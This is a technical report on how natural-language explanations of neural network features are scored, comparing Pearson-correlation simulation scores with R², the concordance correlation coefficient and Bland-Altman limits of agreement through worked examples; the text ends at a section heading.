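# Correlation and Agreement in Scoring Natural-Language Explanations of Neural Network Features

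## How an explanation of a feature is scored

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in ordinary language, what the internal parts of another model respond to. To check a description, researchers commonly give it to a language model, have that model predict how strongly the part will respond to each piece of a new text, and correlate the predictions with the real responses. They call the correlation a simulation score. Since 2023 they have used it to rank descriptions, to compare the methods that write them, and to argue about which parts of a network are worth describing.

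### Features, activations and explanations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers of computing units called neurons. For each token, every neuron outputs a number called its activation. Most neurons respond strongly to only a small share of tokens, and researchers hope those tokens have something in common that a person could describe.

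A single neuron can be given several different explanations. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that responds to town names such as Corvallis, Auburn and Stillwater. An existing method explained it as a neuron for certain US cities, often ones mentioned near a university. Their own method produced three explanations, ranging from the single token "Rolla" to the name of any populated place in the world. These can't all be equally good, and we can't tell which is best just by reading them.

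Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), additional networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Researchers can explain these features as well as neurons, and the scoring procedure is the same for both, so "feature" here means any internal quantity of a network that has one numerical value per input. An explanation is a short natural-language description of the inputs that activate a feature.

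Explanations need an automatic score mainly because there are too many to check by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that manual inspection would not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A language model can write the explanations, but they still have to be checked against the evidence. Researchers who train a new SAE also often compare it with older ones by how well its features' explanations score, as Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

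### Explain, simulate, correlate

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

The researchers first ran a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and selected the excerpts containing each neuron's highest activations. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, GPT-4, as the "explainer", received five of these excerpts, each 64 tokens long, with a number beside each token. To produce these numbers, the program set negative activations to zero, rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 10, and converted them to whole numbers. For neurons active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt gave the full list and then repeated the tokens with non-zero values separately, because they would be hard to spot among long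 runs of zeros. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

The rescaling removes the neuron's original units. A 10 could stand for an activation of 0.5 or 50, and GPT-4's input doesn't show which, so the explanation cannot include that information.

Next, a model called the simulator reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activations on new text. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for this step too. In OpenAI's released code, the simulator's prompt includes instructions that activations range from 0 to 10 and that most will be 0, followed by some worked examples from other neurons. After these come the explanation and a list of the new excerpt's tokens, each followed by the word "unknown".

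The program calculates each predicted activation from the simulator's token probabilities, rather than having the simulator write out a number. The simulator is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each place where an activation belongs, the program reads off the probabilities of "0" through "10", discards all other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and takes the expected value. If the simulator assigns 10% to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, the predicted activation is 1.1. A single pass over the text yields a prediction for every token. However, an 11% chance of 10 and an 89% chance of 0 also give 1.1, so the expected value alone doesn't show whether the simulator is predicting a weak activation or is uncertain.

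Finally, the program pools the predicted and real activations for every token of every test excerpt and computes a single Pearson correlation. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the pairs of activations fall exactly on a rising straight line. Bills and colleagues scored either on five random excerpts or on a mixture of five top-activating and five random ones, which gives 640 pairs for each neuron. Unlike an average of the correlations for separate excerpts, the pooled correlation gives a simulator some credit for predicting which excerpts are more active, even if it can't predict which tokens are responsible.

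Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

### Three scores in the code, one preferred

OpenAI's code can store two other scores alongside the correlation. R² is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared variation of the real activations. The absolute-error score is one minus the ratio of the average absolute error to the average absolute size of the real activations. Both scores reach 1 only when every prediction equals the real value. R² is negative when the predictions do worse than guessing the feature's average every time, and the absolute-error score is negative when they do worse than guessing zero every time.

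The three scores can differ widely even in a simple case. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a feature with the explanation "legal terminology" and the text "the lawyer went to the court". The simulator might predict 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for everything else. If the real activations are 2.5 for "lawyer", 2 for "court" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 1, R² is about −12, and the absolute-error score is −2. Dividing every prediction by four would make all three scores 1.

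Calibration converts the simulator's predictions to the units of the real activations, usually with a fitted slope and intercept. OpenAI's code supports calibration but returns the correlation as the preferred score. This score is unusable if the simulator predicts 0 on every token, because a correlation with a constant is undefined.

The programmers' comments help to explain the preference. They call the 0 to 10 scale arbitrary and warn against interpreting its values as neuron activations. They add that different scales may not be related by a linear transformation, so there may be no slope and intercept that convert one exactly into the other. If the predictions have no real units, it is understandable to choose a measure that doesn't depend on units.

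Bills and colleagues also had some evidence for using correlation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the team found it a reasonable stand-in for a test that takes more computation, in which the predicted activations replace the real ones inside the network. The team also checked that people tended to prefer the explanations that scored well. This is decent support for using correlation to tell better explanations from worse ones, but weaker support for treating a correlation of 0.8 as a measure of how much of a neuron's behavior an explanation captures, which is roughly how OpenAI described its high-scoring neurons to the public.

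### How the practice spread

Researchers working on SAEs soon adopted the procedure. According to Zhang and Wang, Cunningham and colleagues used it to argue that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons or random directions in a network's internal space. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied a slightly different version to all 4,096 features of one SAE. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists this version under Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the values rather than the values themselves.

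*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, was the largest early application to a newer model. The team released explanations for all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompting a large simulator for each candidate explanation was too slow and expensive at that scale, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the 0 to 10 values directly. They kept the pooled Pearson correlation.

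Their pipeline also used the score to choose explanations. An explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron, and the one with the highest correlation went into the database. Candidates' scores could differ widely. In an example from the final layer, a vague description about technical terms and official documentation scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. On average, the automated explanations scored 0.61 and human-written ones scored 0.55. This comparison somewhat favors the automated explanations, because they had already been selected using the same kind of score.

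NeuronScope, from January 2026, goes further in this direction. Liu and colleagues break a neuron's explanation into separate meanings, then have GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the explanation of each one, giving it the earlier versions and their scores. Each round produces eight candidates and keeps the best, for up to five rounds. The score is again the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. In four layers each of three open models, rewriting raised the average score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Any kind of error that correlation ignores matters more when the score guides the rewriting than when it only grades finished explanations, because nothing in the process then pushes the explanations to avoid that error.

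Other work from 2026 keeps the correlation while changing what goes into it:

- *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has Google's Gemini Flash write its 0 to 10 predictions out as a list, with no probabilities involved.
- *LINE* (2026) explains neurons in vision models, and an image-and-text model called SigLIP does the simulating.
- *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) scores SAE features of vision models on ten held-out images apiece, few enough that a genuine but modest correlation can fail a significance test.
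- *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on SAEs for medical search, correlates a predicted probability with a yes-or-no label over at most six texts per feature.

In the medical case, the target is whether the feature is among the strongest on a text or inactive, rather than its activation. "The correlation" of an explanation can therefore refer to different comparisons, and a 0.5 in one paper isn't obviously comparable to a 0.5 in another. Other tests don't use correlation and take less compute. They ask a model only whether a feature is active on a text, and Zhang and Wang count them as the other dominant approach.

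### What the score is meant to measure

Liu and colleagues present their correlation as a measure of faithfulness, a word researchers use in several senses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that existing criteria disagree even about how to rank explanations of a model's response to a particular input.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a feature as a function from input to activation. They argue that the goal of an explanation is to give people an understandable approximation of that function. In this report, faithfulness means how well an explanation approximates the function. This definition leaves out a feature's effects on the rest of the network, which an explanation could get wrong while predicting every activation correctly.

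It also doesn't specify what counts as a good approximation. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a good explanation should describe which inputs cause a high activation and which do not. This requirement is weaker than approximating a function in the ordinary mathematical sense, which means getting close to its values. An explanation could meet it without implying anything about how high the activations go, or whether "lawyer" activates the feature slightly more than "court" or ten times as much.

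Statisticians call the two standards association and agreement. Association is the degree to which two series rise and fall together, whatever their units. Agreement is the degree to which their values are the same. The simulation score measures association, while R² and the absolute-error score in OpenAI's code depend on agreement.

An explanation's predicted activations can rise and fall exactly with the real ones and still have the wrong values, like readings from a bathroom scale that adds four kilograms to everyone's weight. Scoring an explanation therefore requires deciding whether it should get full marks in this case or lose credit for the wrong values.

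## What correlation measures and what it ignores

A bathroom scale that adds four kilograms to every reading has a perfect Pearson correlation with the true weights, and so does one that reads double. Pearson correlation subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any constant offset or positive scaling factor. A simulator therefore loses no score if its predicted activations are all too high by the same amount or too large by the same factor, but it does if it gets their relative pattern wrong.

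### Pearson's formula

Write a for the real activation on a token and p for the simulator's prediction. Over all the test tokens, the real activations have mean ā and standard deviation sₐ, and the predictions have mean p̄ and standard deviation sₚ. The covariance is the average of (a − ā)(p − p̄). A token adds to it when both values lie on the same side of their means, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. Pearson's r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

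r = cov(a, p) / (sₐ sₚ)

Now replace every prediction p with mp + n, where m is positive. The proof that r stays the same takes two lines:

1. The mean prediction becomes mp̄ + n, so each prediction's distance from the mean changes from p − p̄ to m(p − p̄), and n drops out.
2. The covariance and the predictions' standard deviation are therefore both m times as large, and m cancels in the ratio.

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof and extends it to negative m, which reverses the sign of r without changing its magnitude.

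OpenAI's released code relies on this property when it correlates predictions on the 0 to 10 scale with the neuron's real activations in their original units. As Chen points out, the optional calibration step does not change the simulation score if the fitted line has a positive slope.

An explanation therefore also gets no credit for describing how strongly a feature responds overall. Suppose two explanations read "responds strongly to legal terms" and "responds weakly to legal terms", and the simulator's predictions from the second are all exactly half its predictions from the first. The two explanations get the same score, although at most one of them is right.

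### Three simulators and ten tokens

A small example makes the differences between measures easier to follow. A feature has an activation of 0 on eight tokens, then 4 on the ninth and 6 on the tenth. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4.2. Three simulators predict these activations:

- Simulator A predicts twice the real value plus 1, which gives eight 1s, then 9 and 13.
- Simulator B predicts eight 0s, then 6 and 4. It finds both active tokens and puts them in the wrong order.
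- Simulator C predicts seven 0s, then 5, 5 and 5. It finds both active tokens, gives them the same strength, and adds a false alarm on the eighth token.

A's correlation is 1, because its predictions are a straight-line function of the real activations. B's is 0.90 and C's is 0.75.

But A's predictions are the furthest from the real values. Its mean squared error (MSE), the average of (p − a)², is 8.2, compared with 0.8 for B and 2.7 for C.

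### Splitting the squared error

The MSE divides exactly into three parts, only one of which depends on r. To derive them, write the error on a token as a constant plus a remainder:

p − a = (p̄ − ā) + [(p − p̄) − (a − ā)]

Then square both sides and average over the tokens. The cross term vanishes, because the part in square brackets averages to zero. What remains is the squared difference of the means, plus the average square of the bracket, which expands to sₚ² + sₐ² − 2 cov(a, p). Since the covariance equals r sₐ sₚ, rearranging gives

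MSE = (p̄ − ā)² + (sₚ − sₐ)² + 2 sₐ sₚ (1 − r)

The first part is the squared bias, where bias is the average prediction minus the average real activation. The second part is the squared difference between the standard deviations. It measures scale error, meaning predictions that vary more or less than the real activations. The third part is zero when r is 1.

| Simulator | Squared bias | Squared difference of standard deviations | Part that depends on r | MSE | r |
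|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0 | 8.20 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.39 | 2.70 | 0.75 |

Correlation ignores all of A's error, which is in the average and spread of its predictions, but measures all of B's. C has a little of both kinds of error, because one extra 5 raises its average prediction and slightly widens the spread.

The split holds for any set of predictions. Yan and colleagues use it to explain why models trained to reduce squared error and raise correlation at the same time often stop improving in correlation early while their squared error keeps falling. A model can keep lowering its squared error by adjusting the mean and spread of its predictions without changing r. They found this pattern on all eight of the standard regression datasets on which they trained transformers. The two measures can therefore diverge in ordinary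 use as well as in constructed examples.

In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, a study of river-flow models, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) warn that many different combinations of the three parts add up to the same MSE. In the ten-token example, adding about 0.89 to every real activation gives predictions with an MSE of 0.8, the same as B's. B has the order of the active tokens wrong, while these predictions are slightly high everywhere, and we can't distinguish the two errors from the MSE alone.

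### R² and the best possible rescaling

An MSE of 0.8 is small for a feature whose activations run into the hundreds and large for one that never exceeds 1. R² removes this dependence on units by comparing the MSE with the variance of the real activations:

R² = 1 − MSE / sₐ²

The variance is the MSE of a simulator that predicts the feature's average on every token, so an R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than that constant guess. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) calls this score by its name in hydrology, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. In the example, B has an R² of 0.81 and C has 0.36. A has −0.95, because its MSE is nearly twice that of a constant guess of 1. Correlation ranks the simulators A, B, C, while R² ranks them B, C, A.

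R² can be negative when it is used to score a simulator's predictions. The research-methods blog Data Colada explains that in an ordinary regression R² is the percentage of variance explained, which can't be negative. An ordinary regression chooses its slope and intercept to fit the data being scored. A simulator does not see the real activations on the test texts, so its predictions can be worse than predicting the average activation every time, which makes R² negative.

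The connection between R² and r becomes clear when the formula for the MSE goes into the definition of R². Completing the square gives a version that Gupta and colleagues credit to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1988:

R² = r² − (r − sₚ/sₐ)² − ((p̄ − ā)/sₐ)²

Both subtracted terms are squares, so R² can never exceed r². Linearly rescaling the predictions changes their mean and spread but not r². The best rescaling makes the means equal and the predictions' standard deviation r times that of the real activations, which sets both subtracted terms to zero and makes R² equal to r². So r² is the R² a simulator would have if its predictions were rescaled with the best slope and intercept, chosen using the real activations.

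For A, the best rescaling halves each prediction and subtracts one half, which raises R² from −0.95 to 1. For B, the best rescaling raises R² only from 0.81 to 0.82. For C, it changes each 5 to 3.33 and leaves the zeros alone, which raises R² from 0.36 to 0.56. Rescaling cannot improve C further because C makes the same prediction for tokens whose real activations are 0, 4 and 6.

An explanation with a simulation score (correlation) of 0.8, the level OpenAI singled out in its GPT-2 XL results, has an r² of 0.64. Even the best linear rescaling of its predictions leaves 36% of the feature's variance unexplained, and the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 60% of the feature's standard deviation. A correlation of 0.61, the average for Transluce's automated explanations, gives an r² of 0.37. These r² values are upper limits on the R² of the predictions without rescaling, which could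 be anywhere below them.

Choosing among simulators by R² can favor predictions that vary too little. For a given correlation r, R² is highest when the spread of the predictions is r times the real spread, which is too small whenever r is below 1. Rescaling lowered C's 5s to 3.33, the average of 0, 4 and 6, which is lower than either of the real active values. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* explains that minimizing squared error leads a model to predict the average outcome given the information it has. When Gupta and colleagues tuned a model of the river Pitten in Austria to maximize R², the simulated flow varied only 0.90 times as widely as the real flow, and such models tend to underestimate floods. A simulator tuned in the same way would tend to underestimate a feature's strongest activations, which are the ones that explanations are mostly about.

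In response, Gupta and colleagues proposed the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines the same components differently. It takes r, the ratio of the standard deviations and the ratio of the means, measures how far the three are from their ideal value of 1, and subtracts that distance from 1. A scores −1.24, B scores 0.90 and C scores 0.43, the same ranking as with R², but shrinking a simulator's predictions no longer raises its score. The concordance correlation coefficient, used mainly in medicine, also combines correlation, bias and scale error in one number.

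### "Explained variance" has several formulas

Papers that report R² or "explained variance" don't always calculate the same thing. In 1985, Tarald Kvålseth classified eight existing R² formulas and proposed a ninth, according to *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to kvr2, a teaching package for the R programming language. The formulas agree for a linear regression with an intercept but can give very different values in other cases. A simulator's raw predictions don't come from such a regression, so their score can depend on the formula used.

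The table applies six formulas to the ten-token example. The first is the one defined above.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − MSE / variance of the real activations | −0.95 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 1 − MSE / average square of the real activations | −0.58 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 1 − variance of the errors / variance of the real activations | 0 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Squared correlation, r² | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
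| Variance of the predictions / variance of the real activations | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 − average over tokens of (squared error / squared distance from the mean) | −0.27 | 0.94 | −1.52 |

B scores well on all six formulas. A's scores range from −0.95 to 4, and A ranks first on two of them. The third formula replaces the mean squared error with the variance of the errors, which removes bias but keeps scale error, so it measures something between pure association and full agreement. Squared correlation is the most confusing of the six because it is often called R² but ignores everything that distinguishes R² from r.

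The last formula resembles the first, but it divides squared error by variation for each token and then averages the ratios, instead of dividing the totals. This gives great weight to tokens whose real activation is near the mean. C's false alarm falls on such a token, which is enough to put C below A.

This formula has already caused confusion in research on SAEs. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, tested whether SAEs rebuild a small model's internal state any better than plain clustering, which replaces each state with the center of the nearest cluster. He initially reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs using more than 100 features at a time could match it. But he had calculated his own figures with one formula and taken the SAE figures from a source that used the token-by-token formula. With the same formula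 for both, clustering explained 72 to 87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than the better ones. Heimersheim then regarded the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. The two formulas gave roughly proportional results in his comparisons, so he could have used either one consistently. The table shows that the choice of formula can matter more for explanations, because a few false alarms on quiet tokens can reverse a ranking.

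### A few strong activations decide most of the score

The features that researchers explain are inactive on most tokens, so their mean activation is close to zero. Because a token's influence on r depends on how far its activation is from the mean, inactive tokens have little influence and active ones have a lot.

In the example, the squared distances from the mean add up to 42. The eight silent tokens contribute 8 of that, the token at 4 contributes 9, and the token at 6 contributes 25, so one token in ten accounts for 60% of the variation. The imbalance grows as features become sparser. If a feature takes the same value whenever it is active, the silent tokens' share of the variation equals the active tokens' share of the text. For example, if such a feature is active on 1% of tokens, the silent 99% contribute only 1% of the variation.

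Suppose two simulators are each exactly right on nine of the ten tokens and predict 0 on the other. The one that misses the activation of 4 has a correlation of 0.81, and the one that misses the activation of 6 has a correlation of 0.49. Both find one of the two active tokens, but missing the activation that is 50% larger lowers the score from one that most researchers would call good to one they would call mediocre. An explanation that describes a feature's few strongest activations can therefore score well even if it leaves out a larger number of weak ones.

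A false alarm on a silent token lowers the correlation because it makes the predictions more variable without adding to the covariance. This is most of the reason C scores below B. Extra silent tokens that the simulator predicts correctly soon stop making any difference. Adding 990 of them to the example, with B and C predicting 0 on each, raises B's correlation only from 0.90 to 0.92 and C's from 0.75 to 0.80.

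The same sparsity makes R² very sensitive to a small constant error. On the 990 extra tokens A predicts 1, as it does on every other silent token. Its correlation is still exactly 1, but its R² drops from −0.95 to about −20. The average error per token is smaller than before, but the variance in the denominator has fallen from 4.2 to 0.05 because the feature is now almost always zero. This is a problem for simulators that use expected values, as OpenAI's does. A language model rarely puts all its probability on "0", so such a simulator tends to predict a little above zero on every silent token, and for a sparse feature that error alone could make R² negative.

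A simulator can also reach a high correlation without predicting strength at all. Chen derives a formula for a rule that marks one token in each text, when that token is the only active one. The same algebra covers any simulator that predicts 1 on exactly the active tokens and 0 elsewhere:

r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Here π is the share of tokens that are active, and κ is the standard deviation of the active tokens' activations divided by their mean. In the ten-token example, π and κ are both 0.2, so the correlation is 0.98, well above B's 0.90, even though B also predicts which active token is stronger. For a very sparse feature, the correlation is about 0.89 if κ is 0.5 and about 0.71 if κ is 1. So a simulator can score near 0.9 if it finds every active token but gives no information about how active each one is. Checking whether an explanation captures differences in strength would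 require comparing the score with this on-or-off baseline or calculating a separate correlation for the active tokens.

### Predictions in the right order on a curved scale

Correlation doesn't change when a simulator's predictions are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant, but it can change when their units are changed nonlinearly. A simulator can put every token in the right order and still score below 1 because its predictions don't lie on a straight line against the real activations.

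Suppose that a simulator predicts eight 0s, then 1 and 10. It ranks the tokens correctly but exaggerates the gap between the two active ones. Its correlation is 0.87, lower than the 0.90 of simulator B, which puts those two in the wrong order. A milder nonlinear distortion lowers the correlation less. For example, predicting the square of each real activation gives eight 0s, then 16 and 36, and a correlation of 0.98.

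Chen's general rule is that an increasing transformation of the predictions is guaranteed to leave r unchanged only if it is linear on the values the simulator uses. A simulator that uses just two values always meets this condition, because a straight line passes through any two points. C predicts only 0 and 5, so replacing the 5s with 25s or 500s would leave its correlation at 0.75. The more finely a simulator grades its predictions, the more a nonlinear scale can lower its correlation.

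This weakens the usual defense of correlation, which is that the simulator's 0 to 10 scale is arbitrary. Pearson's r suits a scale with an unknown zero point and unit, because it ignores both, but only if the steps are evenly spaced. OpenAI's programmers warned that they might not be, so going from 2 to 4 needn't mean the same change as going from 8 to 10. In that case, r lowers a simulator's score for uneven spacing, which nobody intended to test. The rank-based Spearman correlation would give the curved predictions above a perfect score.

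### Why the example doesn't settle the choice

This arithmetic doesn't show whether A is the best or the worst of the three simulators. R² penalizes bias and scale error and r doesn't, so the opposite rankings follow from the definitions. The reason for choosing between the two measures has to come from outside the formulas, and it differs between fields. Gupta and colleagues want a river model to reproduce the total volume of water, the spread of flows and their timing, since a forecast of twice the real flow would be a failure however well it tracked the rises and falls. Yan and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which researchers who predict gene activity from images of tissue often learn more from the relative pattern than from the exact amounts.

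The argument for ranking A first is that its errors are consistent, so the same two numbers correct all ten predictions exactly. B is wrong about the feature itself, because it predicts the stronger activation on the wrong token. C can't distinguish a silent token from an active one. If an explanation is supposed to tell us what a feature responds to, A's predictions contain the whole answer, while B's and C's contain only part of it.

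The case against A is that neither the explanation nor A's predictions contain the two numbers. Only someone who already has the real activations can work them out, and that person has less need for a simulator. Taken at face value, A's predictions mean that the feature is active on all ten tokens, when it is inactive on eight.

The shift and the doubling may also deserve different treatment. Doubling is equivalent to a change of units, and a simulator that isn't given the feature's units can hardly be expected to match its scale. Zero has a more definite meaning, because OpenAI's prompt to the simulator states that most activations will be 0. On that reading, A's scale error is harmless, but its prediction of 1 on every token where the feature is inactive is a real mistake. Pearson's r ignores both errors, R² penalizes both, and a measure that allowed rescaling but not shifting would penalize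 only the shift.

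## Correlation versus agreement in medicine and psychometrics

Medical researchers often test whether a cheaper or less invasive instrument can replace an established one by measuring the same patients with both and comparing the readings. By the mid-1980s they nearly always summarized the comparison with Pearson's r, which the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland thought was a mistake. Psychologists were having a related argument about judges who rate the same people. The two fields developed several alternatives to correlation that we could use to score explanations, as well as a good case for keeping it.

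### Two flow meters and seventeen people

Altman and Bland first made their objections in *Measurement in medicine* (1983), a paper for statisticians. In *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003), they recalled that they had mainly wanted to expose misleading methods and had not detailed their alternative because it seemed so obvious to them. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) then explained it to doctors with a worked example. It became one of the most cited papers in medical statistics, with more than 27,000 citations by the time of their retrospective, *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*.

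The example uses peak flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Bland took readings from 17 colleagues and relatives with a standard Wright peak flow meter and a smaller "mini" version. Readings on the standard meter ranged from 178 to 656 liters per minute, and the correlation between the two meters was 0.94.

The two meters disagreed considerably for some people, although most researchers would have declared them equivalent based on the correlation. One person scored 178 on the large meter and 259 on the mini, and another scored 423 and 350. A doctor who switched meters between appointments could mistake differences of this size for a change in the patient's lungs.

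### The case against correlation

Bland and Altman point out that r is 1 if the pairs of readings lie on any rising straight line, but two instruments agree only if the pairs lie on the line of equality, where both readings are the same. Their example is a skinfold caliper, which measures a double thickness of fat. Halving every caliper reading gives a second series that correlates perfectly with the first, but the two can't be mixed in one set of records because they differ by a factor of two.

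Correlation also fails to detect constant bias. In Bland and Altman's later paper, two methods of measuring bone density have a correlation of 0.98, although one tends to read 0.02 grams per square centimeter higher than the other. In another of their examples, ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging gave kidney volumes that differed by about 25% on average, which a correlation would have missed.

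Bland and Altman also object that r depends on how much the patients differ from one another. The correlation between the meters was 0.88 among people with a peak flow below 500 and 0.90 among the rest. Both are lower than the overall 0.94, but it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each part of the range than over the whole. The upper group has only four people, so these figures are unreliable, but Bland and Altman later showed the same effect more clearly with 100 simulated patients. The correlation between two equally good measurements was 0.86 over all the patients, 0.60 in the lower part of the range and 0.62 in the upper part, even though the measurement error was the same throughout.

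Finally, they criticized the significance test that was usually reported with r. The test's null hypothesis is that two instruments have no linear relationship, but it would be very surprising if two instruments designed to measure the same quantity had none.

This last objection is weaker for explanations than for flow meters. A language model's explanation of a neuron can be wrong, and most of the explanations OpenAI generated for GPT-2 XL scored poorly. Simulated and actual activations may well be unrelated, so a test that rules this out is informative, though it doesn't measure how good the explanation is. The objections about bias and scale follow from the formula for r, so they apply unchanged to simulation scores.

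Many researchers had used correlation even though it didn't answer their question, and Bland and Altman blamed pattern recognition and imitation. A researcher would draw a scatter plot, find a similar plot in a textbook next to a correlation coefficient, and calculate the coefficient for their own data. Others then copied the published paper, and some referees complained when a correlation was missing.

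### Limits of agreement

The alternative starts from the differences between the paired readings:

1. Subtract one instrument's reading from the other's for each person.
2. Calculate the mean difference, d, and the standard deviation of the differences, s.
3. Report d − 2s and d + 2s, the "limits of agreement". If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between these limits.

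For the flow meters, the mean difference (large minus mini) was −2.1 liters per minute, with a standard deviation of 38.8. The limits of agreement were −79.7 and 75.5, so the mini meter could read about 80 above the large one or 76 below it, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical purposes. The limits are imprecise because the sample had only 17 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the upper limit runs from 40.9 to 110.1. Even the most favorable values within the confidence intervals would leave large discrepancies.

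Whether the limits of agreement are narrow enough depends on how large a difference would matter, which researchers should ideally decide before collecting the data. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 liters per minute would not affect a patient's treatment and that one of 100 probably would. They contrast the flow meters with two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, which differed by 0.42 percentage points on average. The confidence interval for that mean difference excluded zero, so there was a bias, but the limits were −2.0 and 2.8, narrow enough to use the new method in place of the old one.

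Limits of agreement have the advantage over any coefficient of being in the units of the measurement. They assume that the differences have roughly the same mean and spread across the range, and that they are roughly normal. Bland and Altman recommend checking the first assumption by plotting each difference against the average of the two readings, and the second with a histogram. If the differences grow in proportion to the readings, taking logarithms often helps.

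Sparse features violate these assumptions badly. In the ten-token example, simulator B swaps the activations of the two active tokens, so its differences are eight 0s, a 2 and a −2. The limits of agreement are about −1.9 and 1.9, which is a fair description of its errors. If we add 990 silent tokens that B predicts correctly, the limits shrink to about −0.2 and 0.2, although B is still wrong by 2 on both active tokens. More than 95% of the differences lie within these limits, but the two we care about, those on the active tokens, lie outside. We also can't take logarithms, because most of the activations are zero. An evaluator who wanted limits of agreement for a feature would have to calculate them separately for the active tokens.

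### Lin's concordance correlation coefficient

Many researchers wanted a single number like r that also fell when two series disagreed. Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed one that measures how closely the pairs follow the line of equality. In the notation used for the simulators, with a for real activations and p for predictions, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is

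CCC = 2 cov(a, p) / [sₐ² + sₚ² + (p̄ − ā)²]

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if every prediction equals the real activation. Its denominator is the MSE we would expect if we paired the predictions with the real activations at random, so Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber, in *Assessing Individual Agreement*, write the CCC as one minus the actual MSE divided by this expected MSE. R² has the same form, but it divides by the variance of the real activations alone.

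The CCC also factors into the ordinary correlation and a correction for bias and scale error. In the version given by VSNi, which makes the statistics package Genstat, the factorization is

CCC = r × C_b, where C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the two means divided by √(sₐ sₚ). If the standard deviations are equal, v + 1/v takes its smallest value, 2. If the means are also equal, u is 0 and C_b is 1, so the CCC equals r. Any bias or scale error lowers C_b below 1, so the CCC is never further from zero than r.

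The three simulators from the ten-token example have these values:

| Simulator | r | v | u² | C_b | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice the real value plus 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B (active tokens in the wrong order) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| C (one false alarm, no gradation) | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The CCC ranks them B, C, A, as R² does, but it penalizes A much less than R² did, at −0.95. Unlike R², it doesn't reward a simulator for predicting too little variation. Shrinking C's 5s to 3.33, which raised its R², lowers its CCC from 0.72 to 0.71. If a simulator predicts 0 on every token, its CCC is 0, whereas r is undefined.

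A CCC reported without its two factors can be hard to interpret. Suppose one simulator adds 2 to every real activation, and another predicts the 6 correctly but puts the 4 on a silent token. Their CCCs are 0.68 and 0.62, close to A's 0.67. Subtracting 2 would correct the first simulator, but no arithmetic on its predictions could correct the second, because it is wrong about which inputs activate the feature. Reporting r and C_b separately distinguishes the two cases. C_b combines shifts and changes of scale, so distinguishing those also requires u and v.

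A more basic limitation of the CCC is that, like r, it can be high even when two instruments disagree too much to be interchangeable. Calculated from the 17 pairs of flow meter readings in Bland and Altman's paper, the CCC is 0.94, the same as r to two decimal places. The meters had almost the same mean and spread, so C_b made almost no difference. They were unfit to replace each other because of random scatter, which was small compared with the differences between people but large compared with what a doctor can tolerate.

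Verbal labels for these coefficients don't help much. MedCalc, another statistics package, cites a 2005 scale by McBride on which any CCC below 0.90 is "poor". On a widely quoted scale that Cicchetti published in 1994 for a closely related family of coefficients, 0.75 or above is "excellent". All three simulators get a worse label on McBride's scale than on Cicchetti's, and neither scale concerns language models.

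### Intraclass correlation: consistency or absolute agreement

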